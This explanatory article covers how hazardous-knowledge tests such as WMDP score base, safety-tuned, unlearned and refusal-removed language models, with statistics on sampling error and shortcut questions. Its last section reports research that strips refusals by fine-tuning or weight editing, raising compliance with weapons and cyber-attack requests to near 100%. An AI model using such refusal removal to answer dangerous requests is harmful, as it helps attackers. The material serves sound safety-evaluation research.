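# Hazardous-knowledge test scores of base and safety-tuned language models

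## What the tests ask and how a score is produced

Hazardous-knowledge tests are sets of exam questions on subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Researchers put the questions to a large language model and use the share of correct answers as a rough measure of what the model could tell someone planning such an attack. Most chat models have also gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and declined to give it. One way to find out is to compare versions of the same model from before and after safety training. What the comparison shows depends on how the versions differ, what the test contains and how the scorer turns a model's output into a mark.

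### Checkpoints before and after post-training

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers then train it on human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

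A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point during training. A base checkpoint comes from the end of pretraining, before the model is trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. An instruction-tuned checkpoint has been trained to follow instructions. A safety-tuned checkpoint has also been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the chat and "instruct" models that companies release are usually safety-tuned. Some developers keep a helpful-only model for internal testing, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. A refusal-removed checkpoint is a safety-tuned model that researchers have altered so that it seldom refuses.

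Base training is much larger than post-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They released checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can run the same test on all of them. They also deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a 100-billion-token stage late in base training, so a base checkpoint may already have been trained on many instructions.

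The influential superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model the format and style of its answers. If so, a base checkpoint and its safety-tuned successor should contain much the same knowledge, and a gap between their scores would come from how they answer. Laubrock's experiments on six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions support part of this. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. On judging whether negated statements were true, the probes performed at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. A tuned checkpoint can therefore outscore its base checkpoint without learning anything new about the subject. However, Laubrock's tasks required judgments about a text in the prompt,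 and the results may differ for recall of technical facts.

### WMDP and its stand-in questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 four-option questions. Random guessing scores 25% on it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics, technical consultants and industry partners, at a cost that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put at over $200,000. (The launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an early count of 4,157 questions, which the final 3,668 replaced.)

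Li and colleagues objected that developers kept existing tests private and that each test covered only a few specific routes to harm, so outside researchers could not use them to study safeguards. The group meant WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for unlearning, which is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a finished model.

The test has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. For each part, the question writers began with a threat model, a sketch of the stages an attacker would have to get through, and then wrote questions that someone might face at those stages. In the cybersecurity part, 1,242 questions cover the stage where an attacker finds weaknesses in a target and prepares to use them. Many of these require the model to read code or interpret data, which takes some reasoning as well as memory for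 facts, so the three parts do not all measure the same kind of ability.

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it, because a public collection of the most sensitive facts would help the people it is meant to guard against. Similarly, one could judge whether someone can bake a wedding cake by asking what baking powder does and why a tall cake needs supports, without asking for the recipe.

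At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality, and the team dropped any that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two additional experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The process removed 122 biosecurity questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test of whether the public questions work as a proxy. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging evidence for the proxy, but it comes from one fairly small model and one of the three subjects.

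Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Safety training puts the inference from a low score in doubt.

WMDP is still in use. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open-weight models: 78.1% to 86.4% on biosecurity, 64.6% to 76.5% on chemistry, and 61.4% to 70.5% on cybersecurity. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biosecurity questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and Meta saw no refusals on either part from the other three.

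Other tests also measure practical laboratory skill, which factual questions can miss. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting of virology experiments, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts regard as high priorities, and LAB-Bench covers research tasks such as literature search and finding errors in protocols. Some of these tests have human scores for comparison. On the text-only part of the virology test, experts score 21.1% according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Meta's four models scored between 23.8% and 40.7%. Newer tests also use more written answers. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, reports accuracies 26% to 46% lower than on the original and attributes the drop to more realistic tasks and open responses.

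### One question, three scores

Consider an invented question: which kitchen powder makes vinegar foam up in a toy volcano?

- A. table salt
- B. baking soda
- C. cornstarch
- D. sugar

Suppose that a model knows the answer, but that its safety training went too far and it now tends to refuse anything about eruptions.

Under letter-likelihood scoring, the scorer gives the model the question and the four labelled options, followed by the word "Answer:". The model does not have to write anything. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the scorer looks up only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Whichever letter has the highest one counts as the model's answer. Li and colleagues scored WMDP in this way. With made-up numbers, the model's output might look like this:

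| Possible next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 |
| A | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 |
| everything else | 0.02 |

B outweighs the other three letters five to one, so the scorer marks the model correct. Because the scorer compares only the four letters, it ignores the 0.90 on "I", and the model cannot refuse under this method.

Generated-answer scoring starts from the same prompt and, in this example, the same probabilities, but the model writes out a response. If it picks the most likely token each time, it begins with "I" and goes on to decline. The grader records a refusal, which usually counts as not correct. The model then gets no marks for a question that earns full marks under the other scoring rule, even though its knowledge of baking soda is the same in both cases.

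The example exaggerates how often this happens when the prompt includes answer options. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used a rule that falls between the two methods. They took the single likeliest token from the whole vocabulary and counted a refusal whenever it was not one of the four letters, so our volcano model would have failed. Yet the two safety-tuned models they tested on WMDP almost never refused under this rule, even on questions they refused most of the time when the options were removed. The prompt told the models to output only a letter, and that instruction suppressed the refusals. A scoring rule can therefore allow refusals that rarely happen, and how often they happen depends a lot on the wording of the prompt.

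Letter-likelihood scoring sometimes gives a lower score than scoring the written answer. Chat models often open with a phrase such as "Sure", so the most likely letter in that first position may not be the one they go on to choose. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the most likely first letter and the written answer disagreed on 51.4% of questions, and the model scored 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written answer. It refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", so its written score there collapsed. For Mixtral 8x7b, a stronger model, the methods disagreed on only 9.0% of questions and the scores were within half a point of each other. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger gap than Llama2-7b-Chat's for another early chat model, Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 30.2% by first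 token and 50.8% by written answer. These models are old, but the problem can arise with any model that tends to begin with a preamble.

Generated answers are difficult to score because a person or program has to read them. On a set of opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching classified 55% of replies correctly, while a classifier they trained for the task classified 99% correctly. Meta used a second language model to extract the final choice because two of its four models occasionally wrote badly formatted answers. Unlike the other methods, scoring generated answers lets a model reason before choosing an answer.

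Cloze scoring does away with the letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, explain that it suits models that have only learned to continue text, for which picking a labelled option is an unnatural task. The scorer shows the model the question without the options, puts each option in turn after "Answer:", and measures how probable the model finds that whole piece of text. A long answer tends to be less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so the scorer has to correct for length. One common correction divides the natural logarithm of the probability by the number of characters:

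score(answer) = ln P(answer | question) / number of characters in the answer

Made-up numbers for the volcano question show why this matters:

| Answer | Probability | ln P | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | 0.030 | −3.51 | 5 | −0.70 |
| baking soda | 0.020 | −3.91 | 11 | −0.36 |
| table salt | 0.002 | −6.21 | 10 | −0.62 |
| cornstarch | 0.001 | −6.91 | 10 | −0.69 |

Based on raw probability, the model would choose sugar, which is wrong. After the correction, baking soda has the highest score (the one closest to zero), so the model gets the question right. Another correction divides by the number of tokens, and a third compares the answer's probability with and without the question before it. These corrections do not always select the same answer. As with letter-likelihood scoring, the model cannot refuse, because the scorer never computes the probability of a refusal.

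Cloze scoring prevents a model from guessing by comparing the options, but it cannot handle an option such as "all of the above". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) kept 1,076 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP's biosecurity part for its cloze version.

The choice of scoring method can change a score by more than most training does. Gu and colleagues collected published results for the same models on a set of school science questions. Llama3-8B, a base model, scored 60.2% in a source that used cloze scoring and 78.6% in one that used lettered options, with 25 worked examples in the prompt both times. Base and tuned models are often scored differently. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, offers cloze scoring for base models and generated answers for instruction-tuned ones. Each method suits its model, but comparing a base checkpoint scored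 one way with a safety-tuned checkpoint scored the other would mix the effect of training with the effect of scoring.

### Four readings of a low score

One possible reason a model does badly on WMDP is that it never learned the material, perhaps because its pretraining text contained too little of it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately created this situation by removing documents on dual-use biology from the training text before pretraining their models, which are now known as filtered models.

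Another possibility is that later training deleted knowledge the model once had. Unlearning methods such as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) aim to do this. Li and colleagues published RMU with WMDP, and it lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 63.7% to 31.2%.

Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but withhold it, as in the volcano example. Li and colleagues describe refusal training as the main safeguard developers rely on, so this explanation is always worth checking for a safety-tuned model.

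Finally, the test may have failed to draw out knowledge the model has, even without a refusal. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall, and also finds facts that it recalls only when it can reason first. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes extreme cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate yet failed to write it in 1,000 attempts, so a scorer who saw only the written answers would conclude that the model did not know it.

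One score cannot tell these four apart. Each pair needs a second measurement:

| Two readings of a low score | Comparison that could separate them | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned, or deleted | The same test on a checkpoint from before the unlearning | A high earlier score points to deletion |
| Never learned, or withheld | Letter-likelihood and generated-answer scoring on the same checkpoint | Correct letters alongside written refusals point to withholding |
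| Never learned, or not reached | Other forms of the same questions, with room to reason, or a probe | Clear success in any form shows that the knowledge is there |
| Deleted, or withheld | Letter-likelihood scoring, then a retest after further training on unrelated text | A score that stays near 25% throughout favours deletion |
| Deleted, or not reached | The same test and scoring method before and after the unlearning | A high score beforehand shows that the test could reach the knowledge |
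| Withheld, or not reached | A reading of the written replies | Refusals point to withholding; wrong or garbled answers point to the test |

Deletion and withholding are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a model can be unable to use knowledge it still has, even when it doesn't refuse to answer. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on their unlearned models using half the questions and tested the probes on the other half. A successful probe shows that the information is still present, but a failed one is weaker evidence of deletion, since the information may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

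O'Brien and colleagues retested models with various safeguards after training them further on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. Such text can hardly teach a model the answers to WMDP, so if the score recovers, most of the knowledge must have been in the model already. Scores recovered quickly in models they had treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, but did not change in the filtered models. A score that stays low does not quite prove that the knowledge is absent, because some other kind of training might have raised the score again.

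For ordinary safety training, the simplest comparison is to score both the base and safety-tuned checkpoints by letter likelihood, with the same prompt. Refusals cannot lower either score. If the scores are about equal, the safety-tuned model can still pick out the answers, even if it refuses to give them in conversation. A lower score after tuning is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost knowledge or may just tend to start its replies with something other than a letter.

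## Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their own models and, for comparison, also tested six popular open-weight models on WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the test. The six included the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-3 4B, from Google. The researchers scored questions with lettered answers by the probability each model assigned to each letter, so refusals could not lower the scores.

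| Questions | OLMo-2 7B: base → Instruct | Gemma-3 4B: base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 67.32% → 66.38% (−0.94) | 61.04% → 63.86% (+2.82) |
| 868 robust | 58.29% → 56.45% (−1.84) | 52.42% → 53.69% (+1.27) |
| 405 shortcut | 86.67% → 87.65% (+0.98) | 79.51% → 85.68% (+6.17) |
| 1,076 in cloze form | 42.94% → 45.35% (+2.41) | 36.15% → 38.10% (+1.95) |

The shortcut questions are ones that other models could answer from the options alone, and the robust questions are the rest of the test.

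The OLMo-2 pair is more informative about safety training, because Ettinger and colleagues later tested the Instruct version on openly harmful requests. It responded safely to 88.8% of the 320 requests in HarmBench and refused 92.0% of 300 prompts written in a well-known jailbreak style. It still chose the correct answer to 845 WMDP-Bio questions, only 12 fewer than its base checkpoint.

### How large a gap chance could produce

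The 1,273 questions are a sample of all the questions that experts could have written on the subject, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is a measure of how different. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each on n questions, the standard error of the gap between them is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For OLMo-2 on the full test, the standard error of the gap is √(0.6732 × 0.3268/1273 + 0.6638 × 0.3362/1273), or about 1.9 percentage points. It is also about 1.9 points for Gemma-3. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap at least twice its standard error, which here is nearly 4 points. Both models' gaps are smaller than that. The standard error is about 2.4 points on the robust questions and 2.1 on the cloze version, and the gaps there are also less than twice the standard error.

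The scores before and after tuning may still differ slightly. For OLMo-2, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.7, so instruction tuning could have lowered its score by a few points undetected. The data do rule out a large loss, because a drop even a quarter as large as the 32.5 points that Zephyr-7B lost to RMU would be obvious in these pairs.

A paired comparison would be more precise, because both checkpoints answered the same questions. The formula above treats them as if they had answered different questions, which adds noise because one set might happen to be harder than the other. The gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one checkpoint got right and the other got wrong. If there are d of these disagreements, the standard error is roughly √d divided by the total number of questions.

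Gemma-3 Instruct got 36 more questions right than its base checkpoint, a rise of 2.8 points. The standard error of that rise depends on how many questions only one of the two versions got right. If there were 128 such questions, about a tenth of the test, with the Instruct version right on 82 and the base version right on 46, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the rise would be clearly more than chance. If there were 382, split 209 to 173, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the rise would be borderline. Which case is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the total scores, but all four checkpoints are public, so anyone who can run them could count these questions.

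Safety researchers already use paired comparisons elsewhere. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests with reasoning mode switched on and off. Paired tests detected rises in unsafe answers of 3.2 to 9.2 points in the three smallest models.

### Answers that a model can pick without the question

Sampling error makes scores less precise, but there is also doubt about what WMDP-Bio measures. Another invented example is the question "Why does bread dough rise?"

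- A. The flour melts
- B. Salt expands
- C. Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which collects in bubbles that the stretchy dough holds in
- D. Water boils

Someone who knew nothing about baking might still choose C because it is longer and more carefully worded than the others. Question writers tend to add detail to the correct answer to make sure it is correct, and they have less reason to do so for the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, 21 points above chance.

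Three language models did better than that when the researchers gave them the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorised test questions probably do not explain Llama 3.3's score, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they were probably responding to many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 "shortcut" questions aside and kept the other 868 as their robust subset. Every model they tested scored much lower on the robust subset than on the shortcut questions. OLMo-2's base checkpoint, for instance, scored 58.29% on the robust questions and 86.67% on the shortcut ones. Even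 a model they had pretrained on heavily filtered data, which gave it far less opportunity to learn the material, scored 49.14% on the shortcut questions.

The split is rough. A question stayed in the robust subset if even one of the three models missed it, so some guessable questions remain. Some of the 405 may also test knowledge. A baker who had never seen the bread question could pick C because it is the only true statement of the four. Robust scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers use "robust" for different sets of questions. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) has a paraphrased set of 811, on which the model under study scored 80.1%, compared with 85.2% on the full test.

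If shortcuts raised the scores of a base checkpoint and its tuned version equally, they would not affect the difference between the two scores. For Gemma-3, they may have raised the tuned version's score more. Of the 36 extra questions that the Instruct version got right, 25 were shortcut questions, although these make up less than a third of the test. Its score on shortcut questions was 6.17 points higher than the base version's, with a standard error of about 2.7. This is the only one of the eight gaps in the table that is larger than twice its standard error, and among eight gaps, one of that size could still be due to chance. But it suggests that Gemma-3's higher score after tuning has more to do with choosing among options than with knowing more biology.

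### Extra practice with multiple-choice questions

Instruction tuning often includes exam-style questions, and practice with the format can raise a score without adding any relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect to make sure that their filtered models scored poorly because they lacked the knowledge, not because the format was unfamiliar.

Two finished models, one pretrained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, were each trained further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The documents were first run through the keyword filter used on the pretraining data so that they would not teach the models hazardous biology. On the robust WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%.

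Both gains are about 2 points, less than the unpaired standard error of 2.4, so the true effect might be somewhat larger or close to zero. Further training of almost any kind changes test scores a little. The practice also lowered MMLU scores by 2.1 and 3.2 points and raised scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 9.7 and 7.6.

A rise of about 2 points after instruction tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything hazardous. Exam practice could easily produce Gemma-3's gain of 1.27 points on the robust questions. Practice can also hide a loss of knowledge. If safety training removed 2 points' worth of knowledge and exam practice added 2 points, the score would stay the same.

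The cloze scores are a partial check on whether multiple-choice practice hid a loss of knowledge. Cloze prompts contain no options, so the practice should help less, and a hidden loss would probably lower scores after tuning. Scores rose in both pairs, by 2.41 and 1.95 points. Neither rise is clearly more than chance, and tuned models may be better at giving a direct answer after the word "Answer:". Still, a substantial hidden loss looks unlikely.

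### Other comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison before WMDP existed. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of ordinary academic and professional exams, and the version trained with human feedback averaged 74.0%. These exams were unlikely to trigger refusals, and gains on some could have offset losses on others. The result was still early evidence that this kind of training leaves exam knowledge mostly intact.

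O'Brien and colleagues also tested two chat models that probably share a base, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is Meta's own tuned version. People generally describe Tulu-3 8B, from the Allen Institute, as a separate post-training of the same base checkpoint, though O'Brien and colleagues do not state its parentage. On the full test, Llama Instruct scored 72.43% and Tulu 69.60%. The order reverses on the cloze version, where Tulu scored 49.81% and Llama Instruct 46.28%, which weakens any inference from the full test that the Allen Institute's training reduced the model's knowledge. Both gaps are also smaller than twice their standard errors. Because O'Brien and colleagues did not score the base checkpoint, the comparison could at most show that the two training recipes lead to different scores, not whether either recipe raised or lowered the score.

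The Olmo 3 models have a longer series of scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran WMDP after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. "Think" models reason at length before they answer, and "Instruct" models do not. The published figures are easy to misread. The report lists WMDP as a safety test on which higher numbers are better, so it gives the share of questions that a model got wrong. Converted to the share correct, the scores are:

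| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 52.8% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 53.6% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 60.6% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 59.8% | 65.1% | 65.2% |

These figures do not include a base checkpoint, and they combine all three subjects in a sample of 734 questions. The models wrote out their reasoning and a final answer, so they could have refused, and any answer in the wrong format counted as incorrect. The scores therefore can't be compared with those of O'Brien and colleagues. OLMo 2 7B Instruct got 66.38% on WMDP-Bio when scored by answer letter, but only 48.4% here.

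The rows are also not independent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the 7B Instruct model's training started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint rather than the base checkpoint, then continued on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed.

With 734 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2.5 points, so the changes in the 7B models could be chance. The 32B models gained 5.9 and 5.4 points between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, more than twice the standard error. Better reasoning or fewer formatting mistakes seem more likely to explain these gains than fewer refusals. The Instruct model's refusals of harmless prompts worded to look suspicious did fall from 13.1% to 1.2%, but the Think model almost never refused such prompts at any stage, and its WMDP score rose by nearly as much.

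More refusals did not lead to a lower WMDP score in a later release of the Think model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests in adversarial disguises, Olmo 3 Think 32B refused 25.6% and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B refused 71.7%. The WMDP score rose slightly, from 65.2% to 67.3%, even though the scoring method would have counted refusals on the multiple-choice questions against the model.

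Model reports from 2026 mostly give separate chemistry and cybersecurity scores only for finished models. *Beam Model Technical Report* measures chemistry by letter likelihood, with scores from 58.6% to 78.2%. Refusals cannot explain the low end of that range, but the effect of post-training is unknown without scores for the base checkpoints. The chemistry part also has only 408 questions, which makes it imprecise for comparing two versions of a model. Meta gives 95% intervals of about ±4.4 points for its chemistry scores and ±2 for biosecurity. At scores near 70%, an unpaired gap between two checkpoints would have to exceed 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

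*RedSage* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity work, covers both base and instruction-tuned models on several cybersecurity exams other than WMDP. The base models had five worked examples in their prompts and the instruction-tuned models had none, so the score difference between two versions of a model would combine the effects of tuning and the examples.

### Why a base checkpoint is an imperfect control

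All of these comparisons use the base checkpoint to represent the model before assistant training, which is only partly accurate for many recent models. Like Olmo 3, they are trained on instruction data in a late stage of base training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), such stages, known as midtraining or annealing, often include instruction data along with specialised text such as code and mathematics.

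The models of O'Brien and colleagues went through no formal instruction tuning, but almost 20% of the 50 billion tokens in their annealing stage came from instruction-following data. The researchers included it to make the models familiar with the kind of task in the test. Much of it came from Flan, a large collection with many multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think this is why further practice added only 2 points. A base checkpoint without such data might gain more from instruction tuning, and the gain would be easy to mistake for new knowledge.

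Some base checkpoints also refuse harmful requests. A base model continues text plausibly, and if the text looks like a conversation with an AI assistant, a polite refusal is a plausible next line. Recent web text contains many such conversations.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because a base model can fail to help in other ways. Latif and colleagues gave harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test to Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training and had another AI model judge the answers. The base checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests and the final Instruct model to 3.9%. Some of the base checkpoint's other answers may have been rambling or useless rather than refusals. A version trained directly from the base checkpoint with reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7%, perhaps because it had become better at answering requests of any kind.

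Developers may also have changed what a base model knows before post-training begins. O'Brien and colleagues note that several have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, without giving precise details. If a filter removed some hazardous biology, the base and tuned models would both lack it, so comparing their scores would not show the filter's effect.

Refusals by a base checkpoint do not affect letter-likelihood scores. Even if midtraining included instruction data, the comparison can still detect knowledge lost later, because the base checkpoint shows what the model could do just before post-training. Measuring changes during midtraining also requires a checkpoint from before that stage, and the public Olmo 3 checkpoints include one.

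## Llama and Qwen models before and after their refusals are removed

Researchers can also test whether refusals hide knowledge by removing a safety-tuned model's refusals. If the altered model scores about the same on WMDP but answers harmful requests it used to refuse, its earlier refusals were not evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made this comparison for 11 models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, refusal safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

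### Two measurements for each model

The Llama models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and the Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Dombrowski and colleagues tested each model as released, then made three or four versions of it with refusals removed. They made most of these 42 versions by further training and the rest by editing the weights. Editing failed on the smallest Qwen model and did not produce a good version of the largest Llama, so those two have only further-trained versions.

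The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP. Its questions are mostly harmless and models rarely refuse them, but even a few refusals would make a model appear to know less than it does. To rule out refusals, the researchers scored models by the likelihood they assigned to each answer letter.

Equal scores before and after refusals are removed don't show that either checkpoint would write out an answer, or could find one without four options to choose from.

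Dombrowski and colleagues measured the compliance rate on a separate set of openly harmful requests, with 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyber attacks. An AI model wrote the requests, and a safety classifier removed those it rated safe. Another AI system judged whether each reply complied or refused. The team left correct answers out of the set to avoid spreading dangerous information, so a reply could count as compliant even if it was wrong.

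### Accuracy held steady while compliance rose

These are the results for biology. The "after" columns give the lowest and highest figures among a model's altered checkpoints.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, as released | WMDP-Bio, after | Compliance, as released | Compliance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 56–57% | 2% | 26–67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 66–67% | 3% | 64–85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 73–74% | 0% | 73–98% |
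| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 80–82% | 39% | 65–100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 81–82% | 18% | 66–99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 85% | 3% | 60–80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 45–55% | 74% | 51–66% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 65–67% | 75% | 62–92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 74–75% | 43% | 91–99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 80–82% | 20% | 95–100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 80–84% | 21% | 92–98% |

Of the 42 altered checkpoints, 34 scored within one point of the released model on WMDP-Bio. In Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, the Llama models typically complied with under 5% of requests before their refusals were removed and up to 95% after. The under-5% figure fits four of the six released Llama models, but the two 70B models already complied with 39% and 18% of the biology requests. The released Qwen models complied with 20% to 75% of them.

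The two smallest Qwen models already rarely refused, so there was little refusal to remove. Further training even made the 0.5B model less compliant. Its answers to harmless questions also got worse, so some of its replies to harmful ones may have become too muddled for the grader to count as help.

The chemistry and cybersecurity results follow the same pattern. For five of the models, these are the figures before and after the researchers edited the weights:

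| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry compliance | Cyber accuracy | Cyber compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% → 40% | 3% → 61% | 36% → 36% | 3% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% → 54% | 2% → 99% | 46% → 46% | 1% → 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% → 65% | 21% → 99% | 57% → 58% | 12% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 49% | 39% → 99% | 53% → 53% | 21% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64% → 62% | 20% → 99% | 63% → 64% | 21% → 99% |

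Editing changed scores by at most 2 points in any subject for all nine models that have an edited version. The largest Llama, which has no edited version, scored 73% on chemistry as released and 72–74% after further training. On cybersecurity, it scored 62% as released and 60–62% after further training.

Removing refusals through further training sometimes lowered scores. One training run lowered the cybersecurity score of Qwen2.5 32B from 61% to 53% and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 63% to 54%. The standard error of such a gap is about 1.6 points, so these drops are too large to be chance, and refusals can't explain them under letter-likelihood scoring. The same run also lowered the 72B model's scores by 4 points in each of the other two subjects. The researchers' statement that removing safeguards does not significantly affect accuracy is therefore true of editing, but not of all further training.

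### Worse answers after further training

General damage to the model probably caused those drops. To check for this, Dombrowski and colleagues gave every checkpoint 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the replies. Every further-trained checkpoint scored 5 to 23 points below the released model. The edited checkpoints ranged from 5 points below it to 1 point above, which is close to what chance could produce with 100 questions.

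Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) explain in their online summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, that the rating did not depend on whether the replies were true. A lower rating therefore means that the model wrote worse replies, not that it had forgotten the trivia.

This kind of damage can leave WMDP accuracy unchanged. After one training run, the quality rating of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93% to 70%, while its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 73%. Someone who asked that checkpoint for help would probably get worse answers than its score suggests. A further-trained checkpoint is also a poor stand-in for the released model without its refusals, because the training changed other things too.

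The edited checkpoints are better for this purpose but imperfect, because removing refusals can also change other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that it made a Gemma model 12.2 points more optimistic on an unrelated task and a Qwen model 7.4 points more optimistic.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

A model is of little use to an attacker if it knows the answers but refuses to give them, or if it answers everything but knows nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements into an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

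effective dangerous capabilities = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

For Llama 3.3 70B on biology, the estimate is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 as released and 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81 after editing. The researchers call the difference, 0.66, the safety gap.

The study found that the gap between estimates before and after refusals are removed generally widens as models get larger. When the weights are edited, the gap grows from 0.36 for the 1B Llama to 0.73 for the 8B, then slips to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with some requests even before editing. In the Qwen family, it grows from 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.65 at 72B. More than half of that increase comes from the released models, whose estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.18 because the larger ones refuse more, while the estimate after editing rises from 0.60 to 0.82. A wider gap can therefore reflect stronger refusals in the released model as well as more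 knowledge.

The product also doesn't show which of the two numbers is high. On chemistry, Qwen2.5 1.5B as released gets 0.44 × 0.67 = 0.29, and Llama 3.1 70B gets 0.67 × 0.41 = 0.27. The estimates are nearly equal, but the Qwen model scores much lower on the test and answers most requests, while the Llama model scores higher and refuses most of them.

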